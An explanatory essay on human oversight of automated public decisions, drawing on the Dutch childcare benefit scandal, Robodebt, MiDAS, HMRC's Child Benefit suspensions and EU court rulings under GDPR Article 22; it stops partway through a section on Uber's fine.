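# Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Fully Automated Decisions Where Human Rights Are at Stake

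## From a machine's output to a decision about a person

Public bodies, courts and employers use software to help decide whether a family keeps its benefits, whether a suspect stays in custody, whether an asylum claim succeeds, or which applicant gets an interview. The software takes in data about a person and produces a score, flag, ranking or proposed outcome. If that output goes to someone who then makes the decision, it is a recommendation, and the arrangement is decision support. "Officer" here means anyone in that role, such as a caseworker, judge, recruiter or police officer. A fully automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement, which means that nobody with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result takes part. European data protection law calls such decisions "solely automated", and courts have had to work out what the term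 covers.

Many of the examples come from welfare offices, and the practice is spreading. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in food-benefit cases. States have a financial incentive to do this, because under a new federal law most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. In Britain, Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the parliamentary committee's report of 14 September 2026 found an AI Bill necessary to protect human rights, and that the government let the deadline for a reply pass without commitments.

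### One claim for childcare benefit

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96 percent for parents on low incomes. It pays in advance and checks afterwards. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the tax office's benefits division ran new and changed claims through a "risk classification model" before paying out. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the mechanism in detail.

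The office scores her claim with a model it trained on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. The training produced a scorecard of several dozen indicators, each with a value. One was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, from which the office could tell how long a person had been in the Netherlands. The values that apply to her add up to her risk score, which is higher the more her claim resembles earlier incorrect ones.

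The next step is choosing which claims officers check. According to the benefits division, officers in principle checked every claim with a score above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring claims below that threshold. The data protection authority also describes a simpler rule, under which the 100 highest-scoring claims went to officers. Under a fixed threshold, whether anyone checks the mother's claim depends only on her own score, while under a quota it also depends on who else applied that month and how many claims the staff can handle.

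If her claim scores above the threshold, an officer receives only a recommendation to check it and cannot see which indicators produced the score. The office holds back her payment until an officer has dealt with the case, as a 2022 letter to parliament from the junior finance minister confirms (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). According to the letter, officers reviewed about 79,000 people in this way between 2014 and 2019, for childcare and rent benefit together.

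The officer may ask the mother for documents and then decides whether she meets the legal conditions. Until the end of 2019 the office applied those conditions strictly. If any information was missing, or she had left a small part of her own contribution unpaid, the officer could stop the benefit and claim it back. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officer could also label her a fraudster however slight the error, and if she then had to repay more than 3,000 euros, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and she lost the right to repay in instalments.

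She could object and go to court. But parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer, so they had little to argue with. When some sued, the Raad van State, the highest administrative court, ruled in favour of the tax office. Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the data protection authority, described that to DutchNews.nl (2021) as a further wrong.

The model's output determined whom an officer would examine, selection alone held up the money, and the officer had no way to tell a good reason for suspicion from a bad one. The ministry says the model never decided anyone's entitlement because an officer always did. That seems right about who made the final decision, but it omits these facts. Still, the whole affair should not be blamed on the model. Amnesty International itself treats it as a small part of a scandal that also involved harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and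 officials who ignored warnings.

### From information to full automation

The Dutch model is somewhere in the middle of a range that can usefully be ordered by what happens if the officer does nothing.

| Arrangement | What reaches the officer | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Facts or a summary, with no proposed outcome | No decision |
| Ranked list | Cases in order of score | No investigation starts |
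| Single recommendation | One flag, risk category or proposed outcome | The case waits |
| Default with a veto | A proposed outcome and a chance to stop it | The proposed outcome takes effect |
| Full automation | Nothing, or a record afterwards | The outcome takes effect |

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that Rotterdam's welfare fraud model turned 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, into a score between 0 and 1. Between 2017 and 2021, officials used the scores to rank every benefit recipient in the city, about 30,000 people, and singled out the top 10 percent.

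Durham's police deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017 to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. An officer then chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, discusses HART in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Officers had the final say, but observers reported that they frequently followed the tool's classification. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. If an officer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated, even though the officer formally makes the decision. The underlying tendency to give an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants is called automation bias.

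Each row in the table shows who must act, but not how much thought goes into the act, and the phrase "human in the loop" leaves this open too. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, defines such humans broadly, as people who take an active part in an automated process to improve its performance or monitor its decisions, including those who clean the training data. For decisions about individuals, it is more useful to define the human in the loop narrowly, as someone who must act before an output takes effect, whether or not they examine it. This includes someone who clicks "approve" 400 times a day, but not someone who can only veto, since the outcome takes effect without any action from them.

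### Cases that no officer sees first

A single system can occupy several rows. The Dutch model sent high-scoring claims to officers, and the tax office approved low-scoring claims automatically, as Amnesty International notes. For parents with low-scoring claims, triage (sorting cases by priority) settled the claim without an officer. Most of them presumably had no complaint, but the office paid in advance and worked out the final entitlement later, so a mistaken approval could leave a parent owing money.

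Triage can also stop a person's payments before anyone checks the case. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit, and claimants who move abroad generally lose it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC matched claimants against Home Office travel records to find people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. This was data matching rather than AI, but the path from output to decision has the same steps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that claimants had jobs in Britain, which removed 12 percent of the matches before anyone lost money. For the rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, so it moved the payroll check, which it judged too complicated for them, to the end of the process.

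It then opened 23,794 enquiries, in each case suspending the benefit at once and writing to ask the claimant for proof of residence. If the claimant did not reply, the benefit ended. This was a default with a veto, but the claimant held the veto and in many cases had to work through a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to use it. The travel data recorded intentions to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the Irish land border also looked as if they had never returned.

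The National Audit Office estimates that 38 percent of the cases proved ineligible, against 54 percent in the pilot, and that 59 percent were either eligible or dropped out after a payroll check. HMRC attributes the difference from the pilot to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by telephone. People did examine these cases, but only after the payments had stopped. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it moved the payroll check back to the start of the process and gave claimants a month to answer before suspending any payments.

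### The rights at stake

Eight rights are most often at stake in decisions of this kind. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers all eight, and the European Convention on Human Rights covers most of them, though it contains no right to asylum or to social security as such.

- Liberty is at stake in Durham, where an officer with a HART category on the screen chose between custody and rehabilitation.
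- Asylum would be at stake if software summarised an applicant's interview and left out the threat on which the claim rests. An officer who read only the summary might send the person back to face it.
- Family life suffered in the Dutch case. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed over 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this count does not establish that the benefit decisions caused each removal.
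- Social security is the right that HMRC's suspensions touched. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* puts the number of genuine, eligible claimants who lost payments without warning at over 8,000.
- Non-discrimination: Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the citizenship indicator in the Dutch model distinguished between people by nationality without objective justification. Lack of Dutch citizenship could never by itself get a claim selected, but it raised the chance.
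- Privacy: the Dutch tax office went on storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens until June 2020, without a lawful basis. For this and other unlawful uses of nationality data, including the one in the risk model, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros.
- A fair hearing requires that people know of the case against them and can answer it. The Dutch office stopped some parents' allowances without sending a letter, which left them no opportunity to show that they had done nothing wrong. The state later counted these parents as victims, and the count is now in dispute: NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper's sources, who say that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims at all.
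- An effective remedy has to address the wrong that occurred. Amnesty International faults the Dutch compensation scheme for offering a fixed sum with no redress for discrimination by the model.

### Counting acceptances and rejections

An override is an officer's decision against a recommendation. Whether an override is good depends on whether the recommendation was wrong, meaning that a full and correct examination of the case would have led to a different outcome. An officer can therefore fail in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations, measured as the share of them that the officer accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting right recommendations, measured as the share of them that the officer rejects. The two shares have different denominators, which is easy to overlook without numbers.

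In an invented caseload of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The officer rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 38 of the right ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected (overrides) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right recommendations | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Total | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

The officer catches 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and accepts the other 30, so the over-reliance rate is 60 percent. The officer also rejects 38 of the 950 correct recommendations, an under-reliance rate of 4 percent. The table excludes cases that triage settled before they reached the officer as recommendations. Nothing marks the 50 wrong recommendations when the officer reviews all 1,000, so someone has to sort right from wrong afterwards, through appeals, audits or a second examination of the same files.

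## Reasons for leaving the decision to a person

Counting an officer's good and bad overrides assumes that there should be an officer. A public body with 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, could let them all take effect and correct mistakes when people complain. People who want an officer to decide usually give one of four reasons: only a person can consider what is unusual about a case, hear an objection and change the result, take responsibility for the decision, or pass certain judgements without degrading the person being judged. Each reason supports a different job for the officer, and a public body can satisfy one while ignoring the rest.

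### Individual consideration

Developers build automated systems by fitting a model to past cases or writing rules for typical ones. Some people's circumstances differ from all of those cases or include a fact that nobody recorded as data. If the difference or the missing fact matters to the outcome, the system will tend to get the case wrong, whereas an officer can notice it and act on it. Decisions with serious consequences should therefore go to an officer.

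Solove and Matsumi (2024) think the problem goes beyond unusual cases, because automated decisions often rely so heavily on quantifiable data that the nature of the decision changes. A social worker might ask whether a father looks after his child well, for example, while a model that scores the family may use little data besides missed appointments. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci explain a related rule of British administrative law in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (2024). Officials must not "fetter" a discretion that a statute gives them, for instance by following departmental policy without thinking about the case in front of them. Unthinking reliance on an algorithm probably breaks the same rule.

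Like a model, a caseworker with sixty files sorts people into familiar types, and the discretion to consider a relevant fact also leaves room to be swayed by an accent or a surname. The best reply to this objection is that an officer can seek new information. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one person investigated the result. Officers need time and authority to do this. If they see only the data that the model has already used, they can add little and may introduce prejudice.

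### Reasons and contest

When the state takes away someone's income or liberty, it owes them a justification. They must be able to dispute that justification, because it may rest on a mistake that only they can spot. Their objection can help only if whoever hears it can understand it and change the decision. If only a person can do both, a person must be available to hear the objection.

This conclusion allows the officer to step in after a machine has decided. Huq thinks a right to a human decision is most plausible in this form. People already shape an automated system when they choose its data and purpose, so the remaining question is when a person takes part.

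Huq nevertheless doubts that people explain decisions better than machines. A defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and the clearest account of a complex model may come from another program. In his Psyche article, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he adds that appeals can increase errors. For example, wealthy parents might lodge most of the objections to their children's grades, and fallible reviewers might then raise grades that were rightly low.

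Explaining a decision clearly does not correct it if it is wrong. Language models can now read a claimant's letter and respond to it, so it is harder to argue that only a person can understand an objection. But somebody still needs the authority to set the decision aside, and a claimant has little reason to trust a second machine that the same office runs on the same data. Some people are less likely to appeal than others, which seems a reason to make appealing easier and to recheck similar files whenever an appeal succeeds. Being heard by an official may also encourage people to obey the law afterwards. Huq cites research by Tom Tyler and others that links the two, although later work has challenged the evidence.

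### Responsibility

A named person should make each decision, so that when a decision is wrong, someone has to explain the mistake, put it right and, if they were careless, face consequences. Software cannot lose its job or pay compensation. If no person made the decision, the programmer can blame the specification, the manager can blame the supplier, and the affected person has nobody to hold to account.

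The last step of the argument is the weak one, because an officer can have their name on a decision without controlling it. An officer who has three minutes per file and cannot see how a score was produced would take the blame for errors that other people made months earlier. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises governments for relying on this kind of oversight as a safeguard. Defenders of the argument can accept this point and say that responsibility should lie with the people who have control, mainly the officials who chose the system, its data and its thresholds. The argument then still requires a responsible person, but not an officer for every case.

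### Dignity

Some decisions judge a person's character, such as a finding that she lied to get money or that he is dangerous. Whoever makes such a judgment should understand what it means to receive one. A machine does not, so it treats the person as an item to sort, however accurate it is. People should therefore make these judgments. Solove and Matsumi argue similarly that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations which algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. The argument applies much more strongly to fraud findings and detention than to calculating a rent subsidy.

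Huq answers that people often find human decision-makers degrading. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge someone in minutes, discuss their failings in public and dislike them. An impersonal machine could be easier to bear. Huq suspects that the demand for a human is little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. He also argues that the hope for mercy cannot support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

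These points show that officers can humiliate people, but not that a machine can condemn someone respectfully, so they will not persuade a person who thinks condemnation needs a human being behind it. The reply on mercy also overlooks that a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have someone with the power to pardon read the petition. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan ties the law's moral claim on citizens to their taking part in its procedures. Huq does not find this idea compelling, but admits that he may have no complete response to it. This looks like a disagreement about values that no experiment will settle.

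### The case for automation, and Huq's alternative

The Australian Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) lists ambiguous and frequently amended laws, high staff turnover and pressure of work among the reasons officers make mistakes. A well-designed system applies the current rule to every case and treats similar people alike, and its decisions are not affected by fatigue or personal dislike. It can also decide almost immediately, which matters to a family that has no money while waiting for a decision.

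Automated decisions are easier to audit, which is perhaps their least discussed advantage. An auditor can run 10,000 old cases through a model twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and compare the results, which nobody can do with an officer. The Dutch data protection authority could identify citizenship as one of the indicators in the childcare benefit model, whereas an officer who distrusts foreigners seldom writes that down. But an automated system also applies a wrong rule consistently, so it harms everyone whose case fits the rule, not just the people in one prejudiced officer's caseload.

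Huq goes furthest in arguing for automation. He finds no general justification for a right to a human decision in overall accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, or harm to third parties. On accuracy, he cites an estimate by Richard Berk and colleagues that machine-led decisions about whom to release in domestic violence cases could cut the share who reoffend from 20 to 10 percent. He limits his claims to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which enough past data exists. This includes welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing, but excludes many matters that now go to trial.

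Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the people it puts at 20 percent risk go on to do what it predicts. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and discrimination. The court would examine how the tool performs across everyone it covers, and a claimant who won would get a better tool.

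That remedy suits a fault that runs through a whole system, but it does much less for an individual, because calibration is a property of a group. The model behind the 1,000 recommendations could be perfectly calibrated and still have produced the 50 wrong ones. Huq accepts this and describes the right as a claim to treatment by a good instrument more than a claim to a correct decision. A single claimant would also need access to a lot of data about other people to show that the instrument was bad.

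### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced officers with a fixed rule and used no machine learning. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared tax records with the earnings that benefit recipients declared. When the two differed widely, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers what they had paid and when. Officers carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week.

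The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system divided a recipient's annual income equally among the fortnights and compared this average with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the recipient to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded money back.

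Suppose a student earns 13,000 dollars by working full time for 10 fortnights, during which she claims nothing. For the other 16 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives benefit. Suppose also that recipients may earn 300 dollars a fortnight, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. (The figures are invented to keep the sum simple.)

| | 10 fortnights at work | 16 fortnights on benefit |
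|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,300 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings (13,000 ÷ 26) | $500 | $500 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None, as she claimed nothing | $100 |

Averaging produces a debt of 1,600 dollars, and the scheme's 10 percent penalty raises it to 1,760 dollars, although she owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* singles out students as a group for whom averaging is unlikely to work, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

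The Royal Commission found that income averaging broke the law, which tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, and often gave inaccurate results. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

This case supports the argument that people should be given reasons for a decision and a way to contest it. Debt notices gave no explanation of the sum. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact, so the department had reason to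 expect that averaging would apply to most recipients.

Support for individual consideration is more qualified. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". But in a manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases and still raised debts from the tax data when people did not reply. An officer would have helped the student only if required to find out what she earned each fortnight.

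The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department's staff while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. It cleared four others whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The two officials were held responsible more than a decade after the events of 2015, and neither had ever handled a claim. Accountability was also incomplete, because the Anti-Corruption Commission lacked the admissible evidence to refer either of them for prosecution.

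The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that where government automates decisions, there should be a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation, publication of the rules for expert scrutiny, and a body to audit the systems. It does not recommend that an officer make every decision. Forty-six pieces of primary legislation already allow automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department has consulted since the report on a common framework for them.

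### MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. MiDAS flagged discrepancies in a claimant's records, sent questionnaires, reached a finding through logic trees (fixed sequences of yes-or-no rules) and started collection, which could include seizing wages or tax refunds. Failure to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Some flagged cases went to an investigator.

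The official error rates of 93 percent for the computer alone and 44 percent where a person took part come from different reviews, though people often compare them.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Review | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | First, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then some staff involvement | Interim, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
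| Computer, then investigator | Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

Congressman Sander Levin made the 93 percent figure public, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that it covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, so the fair comparison is between 85 percent and 44 percent.

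The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. Their cases may have differed from the start, so the comparison does not show that investigators halved the error rate. The review also covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so the 44 percent figure does not reflect any people whom investigators cleared before that stage.

A great many false accusations stood even when a person was involved. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, gives part of the reason. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This is nearly the same mistake as Robodebt's, even though staff were involved.

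The final review also matters for the argument from dignity because it found that, in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The system was often right about the overpayment but wrong about the claimant's intent, for which an unreturned questionnaire is very poor evidence.

### Where the case for a person is weakest

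When a decision gives an applicant everything she asked for, she has nothing to contest and no judgement of her character to resent, so having an officer decide would mostly add delay. The Attorney-General's Department mentions noise certificates for drones, where the government can approve low-risk applications automatically. Neighbours who have to listen to the drone may still want an officer to decide. The argument also holds only if the approval is final, which the automatic approvals of Dutch childcare benefit were not.

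Even a purely arithmetical decision can be unsafe to automate. If a statute sets the formula for a payment and nobody disputes the figures, an officer who repeats the sum can only add mistakes, but a correct sum can still use the wrong data. Robodebt correctly divided yearly income by 26, when the law required actual fortnightly earnings. A lawyer should therefore check the formula and the choice of data before anyone automates the calculation, and affected people need a way to correct the figures.

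A public body that automates easily reversible decisions and relies on complaints to find the errors may miss many of them. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud findings, only about 7 percent of the total, and the other 62,784 went unappealed. The agency later overturned 43,928 of those unappealed findings, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Reversal can also come too late to prevent harm, as it did for the eligible claimants whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended.

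### What affected people say they want

For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists. The interviews concerned a system Amsterdam had designed to help officials find illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees did not object to the software as such. Thirteen valued its ability to process data, and twelve saw efficiency as the main reason to use it. They wanted a civil servant for fairly practical reasons. Eight expected an official to catch the AI's errors, and eight thought an official would be willing to understand the finer points of a case. Six worried that an AI could not take account of context or let them argue their case. Only three mentioned empathy and politeness.

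Twenty of the 21 people judged the integrity of the process by the basis for its decisions. They wanted relevant criteria and a clear statement of which rule they had broken. Most of this fits the arguments that people should have their cases considered individually and be able to contest decisions. A kind official who cannot change anything would not give them what they wanted.

The researchers then surveyed 223 people, who each read one version of the scenario. Participants rated an official working with an AI as more able and more benevolent than an AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested the same for integrity. Those who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also thought the process was fairer. Whether the model used fixed rules or probabilities had no clear effect of its own.

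The earlier research that Yurrita and colleagues review mostly compares people with machines and finds a preference for people. The few studies that compare a machine alone with a person and a machine together have mixed results, and two found no significant difference. All of these studies measure people's impressions. The survey's participants read that a civil servant would evaluate the output, but they could not know how carefully a real one would do it. A public body could therefore get the same approval even if its civil servant accepted every output.

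### If the AI is more accurate than the officer

If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and an officer working alone would be wrong in 80, full automation means 30 fewer wrong decisions than leaving every case to the officer. An officer who sees the AI's output might do better than either, but that would have to be measured.

The case for individual consideration is much weaker when a system makes fewer mistakes than an officer, because that case rests mainly on reducing mistakes. However, the officer can still do better in a group of unusual cases even if the system is more accurate on average, and a statute may require discretion whatever the error rate. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that operators be unable to interfere with a system's outputs where it performs substantially better than people. People would still do the parts of the work that require empathy and judgement.

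That advice seems to conflict with the right to contest a decision, which is still needed because 50 people still receive a wrong decision. The two are compatible if the officer may depart from the output when the affected person brings evidence the system lacked, but must follow it when the officer merely interprets the same facts differently. Under this rule, people who received Robodebt debts could have successfully challenged them with their payslips, if they still had them and could reach someone.

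Someone is still responsible for the decision when a system is more accurate, but its accuracy is no reason to hold the officer responsible. Responsibility belongs with whoever chose the system and can switch it off.

The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy. People who believe that only a person may accuse another person of fraud can hold that view at any error rate, but in this example they would have to defend 30 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, including some false accusations.

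## When the law treats a machine's output as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies however accurate a system is. An office needs a legal ground for letting its software's output take effect on its own, whether the software is wrong in 5 of 1,000 cases or in 50. The test is whether a person took part in the decision and how the decision affected the individual. The EU's Court of Justice complicated this test in 2023 by holding that a score can itself be the decision, even when somebody else acts on it.

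### Article 22, element by element

The article gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can automate such a decision under one of three exceptions, but must then give the person certain safeguards.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble a decision may include a "measure", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application or online recruitment without human intervention. The word therefore covers more than formal rulings.

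A decision rests "solely" on automated processing if no person has a real part in it. The processing can be very simple. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the test is whether an output has a consequence for a person, whatever the technology is called. Robodebt's division of yearly income by 26 would have qualified in the EU. So would profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, finances or other characteristics. The legal text does not specify how much a person must do before "solely" stops applying. Regulators have published criteria for real review, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets separate oversight requirements for high-risk systems.

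A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, for example when an office stops a benefit or ends a contract. A similarly significant effect does not change legal rights but seriously alters a person's circumstances, as a refused loan or job application can. Choosing which advertisement someone sees is generally not significant enough. The article's wording is not limited to unfavourable decisions, so it can also cover an automatic approval of childcare benefit, although few people object to an approval until the state demands repayment.

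An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Public bodies mostly need a statute. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Consent is a poor basis for a welfare office or an employer, because someone who needs the money or the job can hardly refuse freely. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

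If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute must lay down suitable safeguards. A human can intervene after the machine has decided, which is the form of the right that Huq found most plausible. Other articles of the GDPR require the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

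A separate EU directive covers police and prosecutors. Its Article 11, which would apply to a tool like Durham's HART, bans solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least human intervention.

### The credit score in SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only informed its customers and that they made the decisions themselves.

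The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court answered that the calculation is a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract.

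The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. To assess its effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's statement that banks almost always refused consumers a loan when their score was too low. The score therefore significantly affected OQ, even though SCHUFA itself had not refused OQ a loan.

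The Court also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. OQ could ask the bank, but the bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Two companies could thus divide the work so that neither owed the applicant an explanation. The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds an organisation whether or not the affected person invokes it.

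After the SCHUFA judgment, having an officer at the end of a process no longer guarantees that it counts as decision support rather than full automation, because a court can look at what the officer does with the output. The judgment also places duties on whoever produces the score. The company SCHUFA had no loan contract with OQ, so it could not easily rely on the contract exception and needed a statutory basis instead. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision on scoring was compatible with EU law, and the EU Court left that question for it to decide.

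The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and an acceptance rate is weaker evidence than it looks. In the caseload of 1,000 recommendations with 50 wrong ones, an officer who examined every file independently and never made a mistake would accept 950, while an officer who approved everything unread would accept 1,000. Their acceptance rates, 95 and 100 percent, are close even though only the first officer decides anything. A court would learn more from what happened to the 50 wrong recommendations, how long the officer spent on each file, and whether the officer had any information besides the score.

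It is unclear how far the ruling applies to a single office that both scores people and decides about them. The argument about the gap depends on two organisations being involved, but the broad meaning of "decision" does not. The Dutch childcare benefit model is a good test case, because a high score held up a parent's payment before any officer looked at the claim. If losing the money in the meantime was a significant effect, the hold was arguably a solely automated decision. The ministry's reply that an officer always decided on entitlement would not address the hold, because that decision came later.

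Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other cases of automated scoring. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### What the person can ask to have explained

Treating the score as a decision matters partly because it can entitle the person scored to an explanation. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court set out what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. CK wanted to know why, but the agency claimed its method was a trade secret.

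The Court held that CK could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a person could not use either to dispute the outcome. The Court suggested that an agency could explain how much different data about the person would have changed the result.

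Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency requires 600 points and CK has 570. It could tell her that a bill from 2021 recorded as unpaid lowered her score by 50 points, and that without it she would have had 620 and passed. If she has a receipt for the bill, she would then know to send it. A list of the model's 40 variables would be more complete but would not tell her what to send.

A trade secret does not automatically defeat the request. The agency must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

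An explanation of this kind could have helped the Dutch parents, since it might have revealed that lacking Dutch citizenship had raised a parent's score. But each parent would have learned only about her own case, not whether the model treated a whole group unfairly.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which covers events between 2018 and 2022.

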